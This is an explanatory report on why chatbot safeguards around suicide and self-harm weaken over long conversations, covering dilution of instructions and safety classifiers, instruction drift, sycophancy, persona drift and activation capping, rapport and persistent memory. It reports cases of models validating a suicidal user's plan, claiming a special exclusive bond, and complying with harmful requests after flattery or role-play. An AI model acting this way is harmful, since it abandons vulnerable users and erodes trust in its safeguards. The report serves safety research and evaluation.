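The other explanation is that live trials are too small to detect the problem. Suppose OpenAI tried an old and a new model on 10 million messages each, and 5,000 of each model's messages showed signs of suicidal thinking. If the old model answered 1% of those badly, it would give 50 bad replies. A new model that was 30% worse would give about 65, and a standard statistical test would miss a difference of that size about 70% of the time. OpenAI says its early live measurements have wide error bars for this reason. Seeing no increase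 is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, particularly for very long conversations, which may be a small part of the sample.

OpenAI's deployment simulation method falls between the two. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and labels the replacement with an automated system. Using this method, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its content policies about as often as GPT-5.5. Self-harm was not among the categories that changed significantly, which fits the small difference between the two models in July's simulated conversations.

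To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies and compared the simulated rates of bad replies with the real ones. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors in rarer categories. That is accurate enough to catch a large change in a common problem, but the method could miss erosion because of how OpenAI samples. It selects conversations with equal probability and replaces one reply in each, so a 1,000-turn conversation counts no more than a two-turn one. A model could get much worse late in the longest conversations and hardly affect the average.

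### Anthropic's multi-turn and recovery tests

In Anthropic's takeover test, which resembles OpenAI's seeded conversations, a model continues real conversations that an older Claude model sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 73% of the time, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1.

The 70% counts all the conversations, but the older model had handled only some of them badly. If it had gone wrong in half of them, and Opus 4.5 responded well in all the others, then Opus 4.5 would have recovered in only 40% of the bad ones. Someone in a long chat also normally stays with the model that made the mistake, and that model may be more likely to repeat it than a different one.

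Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on single messages and 86% on multi-turn scenarios. This gap could arise even if the model's replies did not become less safe as a conversation went on, because each scenario gives it several chances to fail. If each scenario contained ten risky messages and one bad reply were enough to fail it, a model with a 98.6% chance of handling each message correctly would pass about 87% of scenarios.

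The Raines' lawyers cite GPT-4o scores of 100% on single prompts and 73.5% on multi-turn tests, which the same arithmetic does not explain as easily. A model that never failed on single messages would not fail just because it received more of them. Either the multi-turn messages were harder or the conversation history affected the model's responses, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

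Anthropic counts whole scenarios while OpenAI's simulated-user test counts individual replies, so readers cannot use the percentages to rank Claude against ChatGPT. OpenAI's tables include only its own models. The independent audits are more useful for comparisons with Gemini, Grok or Meta AI, although their conversations are short.

Anthropic has also had regressions, including some in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it mostly fixed those through the system prompt on Claude.ai. Its standard self-harm evaluations leave out that prompt, so they can show that a model needs such a fix but not whether the fix still works after several hundred turns.

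### Length, position and real frequency

OpenAI's system cards don't specify how many turns count as a "very long" conversation. The term could mean 30 turns or 3,000, and a safeguard that works for 30 turns may fail over the weeks of conversation described in the lawsuits.

The simulated-user scores also average over all replies, regardless of their position in the conversation. GPT-5.5's 93.7% in April could reflect the same rate of acceptable replies throughout, which would be a steady weakness, or a drop from 100% in the first half of each conversation to 87.4% in the second, which might be erosion. OpenAI already scores each reply, so it could publish the results by position without running new tests, though it would also need to separate the effect of position from any escalation by the simulated user.

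Outsiders cannot check this because the system cards do not include the test conversations. OpenAI has good reasons to be careful with them. Many are based on users' private messages, and a public test soon becomes less useful because developers can train on it. Letting approved researchers use synthetic versions, as MIRROR-Eval does, would avoid most of these problems.

It is also unclear how test scores relate to harm in actual use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that undesired replies about self-harm and suicide had fallen by 65% in practice, but did not give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% of relevant replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many undesired replies.

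Deployment simulation could come closer than any of these tests to measuring erosion, because it could use real conversations of any length, many of them with people who were not trying to make the chatbot fail. OpenAI could select conversations that end in a clear disclosure of suicidal thoughts, have the model answer each one with its full history and again with only the last message, and group the results by conversation length. Clinicians would need to judge what each version required, because the history would sometimes contain warning signs that call for a stronger reply.

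## How the length of a conversation weakens instructions and filters

OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it has not said why. The simplest possible explanation is what researchers call dilution. As a conversation grows, the developer's instructions and the user's earlier warning signs make up a smaller share of the text the model works from. Dilution explains fairly well how a system prompt or a classifier could lose its effect, but it is a weaker explanation for the loss of safety training.

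### How a model divides its attention

A language model writes one token at a time. Before choosing each token, it compares its current position with all the earlier text and gives every earlier token a score for relevance. It then turns the scores into attention weights:

*weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens*

The model blends information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. It repeats this in many layers, each with several "attention heads" that compute their own weights, and uses the result to predict the next token. Within each head the weights always sum to one, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

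If a system prompt is 1,000 tokens long and every token gets the same weight, the instructions receive half of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 100,000. Dana, the invented user from earlier, would reach 100,000 tokens by turn 400 if her turns averaged 250 tokens.

Real models do not weigh every token equally. If each instruction token gets ten times the weight of an ordinary one, the instructions keep a larger share, but that share still falls:

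| Tokens in the context | Instructions' share with equal weights | Instructions' share with tenfold weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9% |

For the instructions to keep half of the attention at 100,000 tokens, each instruction token would need 99 times the weight of an ordinary one. Because weight grows exponentially with score, a score about 4.6 points higher is enough. A model could learn to score its instructions that much higher, so training can counteract the tendency toward dilution at these lengths.

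The same arithmetic applies to anything the user wrote much earlier. By turn 400, Dana's disclosure at turn 10 is perhaps 20 tokens among 100,000 others. Dilution could therefore contribute to missed accumulation as well as to erosion.

### Instruction drift

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), by Li, Liu and colleagues, is an early statement of the problem. They had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight turns. At every turn they also replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the reply still followed the system prompt. For example, one system prompt told the chatbot to always reply in French, and the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

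Across 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instructions less as each conversation went on. It also gradually adopted the behaviour prescribed by the other chatbot's system prompt, although it could see only that chatbot's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its instructions.

Li and colleagues then measured attention in a smaller Llama 2 model. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model weighted all tokens equally, that share would decline smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it. They attribute the pattern to the user's messages bringing in new kinds of material, whereas the model's own words resemble what is already in the context. The published plot covers one attention head in 12 conversations, and they acknowledge that it shows only that drift and falling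 attention occur together.

If chatbots drift from their instructions because they pay less attention to the system prompt, raising that attention should help. One proposed remedy, split-softmax, takes the share of attention going to the system prompt and raises it to a power between 0 and 1, then shrinks the other weights so that the total is still one. With a power of 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. Llama 2 then followed its instructions for longer, but its score on a general knowledge test fell as the intervention got stronger. For the same drop in test score, split-softmax did as well as or better than repeating the system prompt overall, though repetition worked better late in the conversation. Most companies that build apps on another firm's model can't use split-softmax, because it requires altering the model's internal calculations.

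Models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also drift from their instructions. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether models keep to constraints on their replies over 50 turns. Performance fell even with a single constraint, given in the first turn. When constraints were added or replaced during the conversation, it fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in the test, also got significantly worse.

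In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, however, models followed early instructions as well or better when the conversation was longer. The researchers had supplied earlier replies that already followed the instructions, and they suggest that the models imitated these. An instruction to reply in French is reinforced this way at every turn, but an instruction about suicide probably isn't during 400 turns about cover letters and a divorce, because the chatbot has had no occasion to follow it. Crisis instructions may therefore be more likely to weaken than the instructions researchers usually test.

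A fix made through the system prompt, such as the line about self-harm that Anthropic added for Claude Fable 5.1, could be effective in a new chat but much weaker in one that has run for weeks. No published test shows whether this happens.

### What remains of a prompt

Xiang (2026) takes a more mathematical approach in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, asking whether anything inside a model still reflects its opening prompt after a long stretch of other text. The title refers to the physics result that black holes retain only a few properties of the matter that formed them.

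The derivation starts from the rule that the weights sum to one. If a prompt has *P* tokens and *t* tokens follow it, equal weights give the prompt a share of *P* ÷ (*P* + *t*), which falls roughly as 1/*t* once the later text is much longer than the prompt. Unequal scores can raise this share, but if the scores have a maximum size, they can raise it only by a fixed factor, so the share still shrinks towards zero as *t* grows.

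Information from the prompt can also reach later tokens indirectly, through the tokens in between. Xiang calls this relay and proves that in standard models it slows the decline only by logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the model can attend to the whole text, so it does not cover models in which some layers attend only to the most recent part.

The theorem guarantees a decline eventually, but it can start very late. In the early layers of one small trained model, the highest and lowest scores typically differed by 17 or 18 points. With that gap and a 1,000-token prompt, the guaranteed decline would begin only after more than ten billion tokens. No chat is that long, so we cannot use the theorem to estimate how much of a system prompt's influence is left at turn 400.

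Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and tracked the difference between the models' internal states. Since the later text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank in proportion to *t*, the amount of later text, raised to a power between −0.55 and −0.7. At a power of −0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference, whereas a 1/*t* decline would leave a tenth. The difference faded at about the same rate whether one word of the prompt was swapped or the whole prompt was replaced with an unrelated sentence.

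Xiang also warns that attention weights are a poor guide to where information flows. Trained models often put heavy attention on the first token, which may carry no useful content. Relay creates the opposite error, since a model can give a prompt little direct attention and still pick up its content from later text. In an untrained model, relay accounted for 73–97% of the trace that remained late in the text, beyond the first layer. This weakens Li and colleagues' case, because a falling share of attention does not by itself show that the instructions have lost their influence.

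To test whether dilution was the cause, Xiang raised the prompt's scores by just enough to cancel dilution under equal weights. The decline became much slower, but the model got 16% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. A milder boost helped a small chat model obey an instruction to answer only in French, raising the share of long outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In a slightly larger model, a boost of this kind also had the side effect of raising the share of outputs that talked about the instruction itself from 19% to more than half. In eight-turn conversations, the benefit was small enough to be due to chance.

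These experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and texts of about 2,000 tokens. Most measurements were on models not trained as chatbots. The results make dilution a credible cause of instruction drift, but they can't be used to estimate the rate of drift in a product such as ChatGPT.

### Neutral text and competing text

The effect of a long conversation on a model may depend on its content as well as its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asking small models for the code. With neutral filler, one model answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar sentences giving other codes, some of them for the same river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens or more.

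The formula for attention explains why. Irrelevant tokens get low scores and add little to the sum, so thousands of them may take hardly any weight from the right sentence, while a few sentences that look like the answer get high scores and take much more. In the model that Liu studied most closely, performance barely suffered until attention on the right sentence had fallen to about 35%, after which performance worsened quickly. If safeguards behave similarly, one could work for a long time and then fail over a few turns, with little warning.

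An earlier study, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), reached a different conclusion. It reports performance losses of 13.9–85% on mathematics, coding and question answering as the input grew. Performance fell even when the filler was blank space, or when the researchers masked it so that the model could not attend to it. Liu objects that masking leaves a gap in the token positions, and that models are not trained on such gaps. In his experiment, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it.

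That undermines the evidence from masking, but not all the evidence that length has an effect. Liu also found that blank space cut one model's score on an exam-style test from 59% to 36%. Length may do little harm when a model only has to find a fact and more when it has to reason, and responding well to someone in distress requires both finding facts and reasoning.

The distinction suggests that 400 turns about recipes and spreadsheets might weaken self-harm safeguards much less than a shorter conversation in which the user keeps saying that she is fine and does not want to hear about crisis lines. Those statements compete directly with an instruction to recommend help. This would fit two earlier results. Nepal and colleagues found that many chatbots dropped the referral after a single refusal, and Kalinich and colleagues found the largest drop in detecting suicidal statements after adversarial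 conversation. But Liu tested secret codes, and applying his findings to suicide is a large extrapolation. He also measured attention without changing it, so his results show that attention predicts failure but not that it causes failure. Content may also weaken safeguards without competing for attention, for example through the persona drift that *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

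### Classifiers that read long text

A classifier that sees only the latest message misses whatever the earlier messages reveal. Giving it the whole conversation solves that problem, but harmless text can then dilute the unsafe part. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 open safety classifiers, counting two of them in both a strict and a lenient setting. It placed a short piece of unsafe text inside harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000.

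The classifiers detected 76% of the unsafe text at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. Their ability to recognise safe text hardly changed on average, so they were increasingly labelling everything safe rather than guessing more.

To separate the effect of dilution from the effect of length, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts that were just as long but contained only the unsafe passage, repeated to fill the space.

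| Text given to the classifier | Detected at about 250 words | Detected at about 32,000 words | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage among harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

About 18 points of the decline therefore occurred without any dilution. The remaining 33 points are a reasonable estimate of the effect of dilution, although text repeated thousands of times is an unusual input and may itself cause errors.

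Two further experiments on six of the classifiers support this reading. Average detection rose from 48% to 70% when the researchers let a classifier attend only to the unsafe passage in a long text, but fell to 24% when they let it attend only to an equally small amount of harmless text. Shortening the input therefore helped only when the classifier kept the unsafe passage. In the second experiment, the researchers strengthened a few specialised heads' attention to the unsafe passage, which raised detection by up to 6.4 points. Making the same change to randomly chosen heads did not help.

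A repeat of the test used real chatbot conversations as filler, since they resemble a chat more closely than Wikipedia articles do. Average detection across the six classifiers fell from 69% to 27%. Classifiers found unsafe text more easily at the beginning or end of a user's prompt than in the middle. This should help with a new disclosure, which comes last, but detection at the very end still fell from 55% to 31% at the longest length. Even 32,000 words is less than Dana's conversation would have contained by turn 400.

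The size of the drop varied widely between classifiers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard fell from 86% to almost zero and often gave no usable answer. A large drop is therefore avoidable, at least up to this length.

Splitting the text into short pieces and raising an alarm if any piece looks unsafe restored much of the lost detection. But it also increased the false-alarm rate on safe text from 16.9% to 29.4%, because each extra piece is another chance for a mistake. And if Dana's warning signs of suicide are spread across hundreds of turns, each piece may contain too few of them to trigger the alarm.

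*LongGuard* covers many kinds of harmful content and does not report separate results for suicidal disclosures. It also does not test the classifiers inside ChatGPT or Claude.ai, and those classifiers may not receive whole conversations. Dilution also would not explain the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI detected the danger and did not act on it.

### Why safety training is harder to explain

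OpenAI said specifically that parts of its model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. A longer conversation can't dilute this training the way it dilutes a system prompt, because the training is stored in the model's parameters, not in text that a model or classifier has to find in its context. The parameters stay fixed during a chat, help produce every token, and don't compete with the conversation for attention.

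Dilution could still contribute indirectly. Safety training teaches a model to react to signs of danger, but the model must first detect them. The classifiers in *LongGuard* also learned their task through training, and they failed when a large amount of harmless text surrounded the evidence. This could explain why a chatbot misses a remark from three weeks ago. It explains OpenAI's own example less well, because there someone has openly stated an intention, and less well still if the latest message repeats it.

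Safety training may rest mostly on short examples. A model that has learned to respond well to a disclosure in the first few turns may not have learned to do so after 100,000 tokens of friendly conversation. The model itself would be unchanged, but the input would be unlike anything it was trained on. Li and colleagues attribute instruction drift to a similar mismatch between training on single exchanges and use in open-ended conversation, though their experiments did not vary the training.

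*DIAL* (2026) comes closer to a test. DIAL is a method for steering a model towards a chosen concept. Like safety training, it acts on every token instead of relying on an instruction at the start. The original version, trained only on single replies, scored lower over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than it did on the same requests sent separately. A version trained on long contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns, while the original had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth. So an influence built into the model can fade as a conversation grows, and longer training examples can reduce the loss. However, the experiment tested steering towards concepts rather than safeguards, and ten turns is a short conversation.

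*IHBench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, offers weaker support. In 24 of 26 model configurations, the chance of completing a task fell as the conversation went on. The odds fell by about 5% per turn for open-weight models and by under 2% for closed models. *IHBench* notes that this difference is consistent with the open-weight models having trained mainly on short examples, but it cannot isolate the cause because the two groups also differ in size and design.

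A developer could answer much of the question for self-harm by training two copies of a model on the same crisis disclosures, one with short conversation histories and the other with long ones, and comparing their responses at turn 400 of a conversation. No one has published such an experiment.

The most direct evidence on refusals in long contexts is mixed. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. They added up to 200,000 tokens of random text after the task, or less where a model could not take that much:

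| Model | How the refusal rate changed as the text grew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80%, to about 10% or to half its starting level |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Stayed fairly stable, then jumped near the model's limit |

The two figures for Grok 4 Fast come from different parts of the same paper, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

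GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% as its refusal rate rose, so the higher refusal rate did not mean that it had become safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so the lower refusal rate did not make it effective at helping with harmful ones. A model in that state is still a danger to a suicidal person because it may not give a coherent reply.

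The arrangement of the text was also harder for the models than that of a chat. Performance dropped less when the random text came before the task, as a conversation's history comes before the newest message. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle texts of this length better.

Even so, refusals rose in some models and fell in others, whereas they should have fallen in every model if long contexts simply wore safety training away. The results fit better with the explanation that input unlike the training examples could push different models in different directions. A developer therefore cannot assume from another company's results that its own model will or will not become less protective in a long conversation.

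## How accumulated rapport changes a chatbot's responses

Dilution depends mainly on how much text a conversation contains, so it could occur in a 400-turn conversation about either spreadsheets or a divorce. Intimate conversations may also weaken safeguards through rapport. Between people, rapport is a feeling of trust and ease, but for a chatbot it can simply mean the record of warmth, shared detail and past agreement in the context window. When Dana, the invented user, reaches turn 400, the model receives her stories about her sister, its own affectionate replies and every time it took her side. That text can change the next reply whether or not the model feels anything.

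Accumulated rapport might change a chatbot's responses in three ways. The chatbot's earlier replies may set a precedent for more of the same. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy or the user's good, may make it less likely to refuse or contradict them. The model may also shift from the role of assistant towards that of confidant, a form of persona drift. All three could operate at once, and a transcript alone would not show which was responsible.

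### Earlier replies as a precedent

By turn 400, the model has written much of the text it is continuing. If its last 50 replies comforted Dana and none suggested that she talk to anyone else, another reply of the same kind fits the pattern better than a sudden referral.

Experiments on reasoning tasks show that a model's earlier replies can make its final answers worse. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared final answers with and without those replies in the context. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 69% of 48 tasks with its earlier replies and 90% without them, while Mistral-7B succeeded on 6% with them and 35% without. When its replies were included, Mistral-7B tended to keep treating the task as incomplete at the last turn.

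*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots. The researchers gave newer models some of the messages leading up to a given point in a conversation, had them write the next reply, and then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with up to 20 messages of context, and in 41.1% with 350 more messages.

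This comes closer to measuring erosion than the audits with simulated users do, because the extra history did not change the user's latest message. But the self-harm conversations came from only six people, and the two percentages do not cover exactly the same messages, because many messages had fewer than 350 before them. There was also no neutral history for comparison, so the rise could be due to length, intimacy or both.

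Moore and colleagues then checked whether precedent explained such changes by accounting for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way. Each additional 100 messages still lowered GPT-5.4's rate of discouraging harm by about four percentage points and raised its rate of relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming a unique connection, by about six points. This simple kind of precedent therefore does not fully explain the changes. Sycophancy did not clearly change with conversation length.

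### When pleasing the user conflicts with protection

Other evidence suggests that sycophancy plays a larger role. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trust sycophantic models more, and warns that training on their positive feedback can make models more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tend to agree more when they have information about the user, although this varies by model.

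Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether sycophancy weakens refusals in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They trained three Qwen3.5 models on a mixture of sycophantic replies and ordinary instructions, then gave them 296 harmful requests. Each request ended with a line that used praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to urge the model to comply. The training lowered the refusal rate by 7.8 percentage points in the smallest model and by 25.3 and 27.7 points in the larger two. A modified version of the training that left the models less sycophantic reversed about 95% of the drop in the largest model.

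Without the emotional line, however, making the models less sycophantic did not reliably increase refusals. In the smallest model, the altered training lowered sycophancy by 43 points but also lowered refusals by 7.1 points. Sycophancy may therefore matter most when something in the context makes pleasing the user part of the task. Weeks of rapport could have that effect, just as a one-line appeal could, but this is an inference because Wang and colleagues tested single messages with no history.

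Sycophancy would also explain some failures better than others. A person who discloses suicidal intent, as in OpenAI's example, may not be asking for anything the chatbot should refuse. Sycophancy is a more likely cause if she has said she does not want to hear about crisis lines, or if she wants the chatbot to agree that her situation is hopeless.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* gives the most detailed account of persona drift. Language models can play many characters, and their later training makes a helpful assistant the default. The researchers, three of them at Anthropic, looked for that character in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

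As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers instructed each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer 240 questions as each one. They averaged the activations over each character's replies and did the same for the model behaving normally. The difference gives a direction:

*Assistant Axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the other characters*

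A reply's position along this direction shows how assistant-like the model's internal state is. Roles such as evaluator and consultant are near the assistant end, while bard, ghost and trickster are far from it. The researchers tested whether the direction influences behaviour by altering the model's activations. Pushing them towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Pushing them away from it made the model more willing to take on another character, sometimes with an invented human past.

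The researchers then had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chatbots stayed within the assistant's normal range when they helped with code or writing, but drifted out of it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Their replies tended to be least assistant-like after emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature, and most assistant-like after requests for checklists or technical explanations.

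To test whether drift was linked to harm, the researchers gave models a character to play in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in harmful replies. Replies near the assistant's end were rarely harmful. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful replies, so distance alone did not determine the result.

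The axis measures only how far a model has moved from the assistant role, so the evidence that a model can become something like a confidant comes from case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama at first described its job as providing assistance and answering questions, but it later claimed that the relationship was special, as it moved away from the assistant end of the axis. When the user said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and then expressed suicidal thoughts, Llama endorsed the idea and did not recognise an emergency. In another case, Qwen promised a user permanent, exclusive companionship and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Nepal and colleagues also observed chatbots presenting themselves as the user's support, a less extreme form of the same behaviour.

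These cases show that a model can drift and fail seriously in the same conversation, even when the user is not deliberately trying to get around its safeguards. They do not show how often this happens, and the users' messages also became more alarming as the models drifted.

### Activation capping

If drift causes the harm, keeping the model near the assistant's end should reduce it. Activation capping does this by setting a minimum position on the axis and correcting the activations whenever they fall below it:

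*new activations = old activations − v × min(position − minimum, 0)*

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length one. If the minimum is 10, the formula adds 3 in the assistant's direction when the current position is 7 and changes nothing when it is 12. The researchers set the minimum close to the assistant's average position and applied the correction in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a character to get past the safeguards, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But those prompts had succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models without capping, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers chose the best settings using the same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones.

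The evidence on capping for suicidal users comes only from the case studies. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognised the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers do not claim that these replies were the best possible, and they did not test the largest commercial models or models trained to reason before answering. Most companies that build apps on another firm's model cannot use capping or split-softmax.

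### The relationship or the user's messages

Drift in a chatbot's responses may have little to do with accumulated rapport. Users' messages in therapy-like conversations are often personal, and a model might answer the latest message the same way even if it hadn't seen the earlier ones.

*The Assistant Axis* partly supports this explanation. The latest user message alone predicted 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each confiding message pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should have predicted the movement better.

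But the subject and tone of the latest message can reveal that it belongs to a long, intimate conversation, so the prediction may partly reflect the history. In another case study, Qwen began by playing a criminal and moved back towards the assistant's end after the user asked ordinary how-to questions. It then refused a harmful request in half of the reruns, whereas it had consistently complied before. The models almost never gave harmful answers to such requests without a character to play, so the earlier conversation still seemed to have some effect.

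The way a user describes the danger can also affect the response. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares two conversations in which the same invented person makes similar disclosures. OLMo-3-7B encouraged the person to seek support when they expressed only distress, but validated their harmful plan when they presented it as part of a spiritual delusion. If supportive replies can worsen a vulnerable user's state, as the SIM-VAIL team suggests, the user's messages would change along with the relationship.

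In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) sent four models the same messages after different histories of personal disclosure. The histories led to statistically significant differences in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%), most often in whether the model accepted the user's view of a situation or challenged it. Changing only the most intimate disclosure or the order of disclosures had little effect. Differences were more common when the histories varied in both intimacy and the number of intimate turns. After four turns of lighter conversation, most of the effects remained, at a median of 58% of their original size.

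The effects were not always harmful. After a user disclosed panic attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol still suggested outside support several turns later, in a reply about a school project. Kwok and colleagues found that a personal history can change a reply even when the latest message stays the same, but they did not test responses to suicidal thoughts.

A better experiment would vary the user's messages and the chatbot's replies separately. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) provides part of the method. Its researchers kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final reply again. They tested ordinary tasks. For self-harm, a researcher could create four histories of equal length, with intimate or everyday messages and warm or plain replies, and end each with the same disclosure. The possible causes predict different rates of protective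 responses, compared with a fresh chat:

| Cause of the decline | Intimate messages, warm replies | Intimate messages, plain replies | Everyday messages, warm replies | Everyday messages, plain replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message alone | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| User's earlier messages | Lower | Lower | Same | Same |
| Chatbot's earlier replies | Lower | Same | Lower | Same |
| Intimacy and warmth together | Lower | Same | Same | Same |

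If protection declined, the researcher could repeat the test with activation capping. A recovery would suggest that persona drift was responsible. Repeating the test with a less sycophantic version of the model would test whether sycophancy contributed.

### Why people may need rapport to disclose risk

Making a chatbot distant from the start might avoid these problems, but some people may then never mention that they are suicidal. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 51.5% had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year.

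Most participants (71.3%) were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%), followed by fear of being judged or misunderstood (53.0%). Fewer said that they could not afford professional support (30.7%) or that they feared what might happen if they told a professional (21.3%). One participant, who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's, said that nobody could watch him during a hospital stay.

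People with such fears may first disclose the risk to a chatbot they trust, and a safeguard cannot respond to something they never mention. Participants who more often experienced warmth from a chatbot also tended to report better outcomes (correlation of 0.36). Those with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits.

The harms were less evenly shared. People with suicidal thoughts reported more reliance on AI, more attachment to it and more harmful experiences. Among those who had actively thought about killing themselves, 66.7% said a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief, compared with 44.1% of the other participants. The survey relies on people's memories and cannot show that chatbots caused the benefits or the harms. It also included only people who had chosen to use AI, so it cannot show how many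 would otherwise have confided in a person.

Participants did not want rapport to mean constant agreement. They ranked honesty about uncertainty and limitations first among seven qualities and emotional warmth last, though warmth still averaged 3.99 out of 5 for importance. Of the chatbot behaviours in the survey, sycophancy was the most strongly associated with bad outcomes. People at higher risk had a weaker preference for crisis resources or a transfer to a human over continued conversation. They could therefore be less receptive to an abrupt handoff, even though they are more likely to need one.

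Clinicians warned in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that a chatbot's withdrawal can make a person feel dismissed. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with simulated users and found that attempts to reduce sycophancy can create this problem. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but in a separate set of conversations, its failures to acknowledge or respect what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

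Another prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9% without making the model colder than it was originally. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the result suggests that a developer can make a chatbot less agreeable without removing its warmth. Their conversations contained only five replies each. It is still unknown how a suicidal person would react if a chatbot became formal after weeks of affectionate conversation.

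## What persistent memory adds across separate conversations

A safeguard that weakened as a conversation grew longer or built rapport should recover in a new chat, but persistent memory carries over part of the old conversation. Memory usually adds little text, so dilution is a minor concern. It matters more which facts the software keeps and how they change the model's interpretation of the next message.

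### How a fact gets from one chat to another

Most memory systems work in three steps. First, a model reads a conversation and writes short notes about the user (extraction). When the user returns, the software selects some of those notes, often by looking for ones similar in meaning to the new message (retrieval). It then places them in the context window, usually with an instruction to personalise the reply (insertion). The model receives the notes but not the conversation they came from.

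AI companies do not publish full descriptions of their memory features, so outsiders have tried to reconstruct them. Their accounts describe a lasting store of facts about the user, a short list of dated summaries of recent chats, and tools that let the model add or delete entries. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) drew on such accounts to build a similar system with up to 6,144 tokens of memory. Dana, the invented user from earlier, had produced about 100,000 tokens by turn 400, so this memory could hold at most about 6% as much text as her conversation.

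### Two opposite failures in one invented case

Suppose Dana opens a new chat a month later. The software has saved four notes: she is looking for work, she is getting divorced, walks by the lake calm her, and she dislikes being told to call helplines. It has not saved that she disclosed suicidal thoughts at turn 10.

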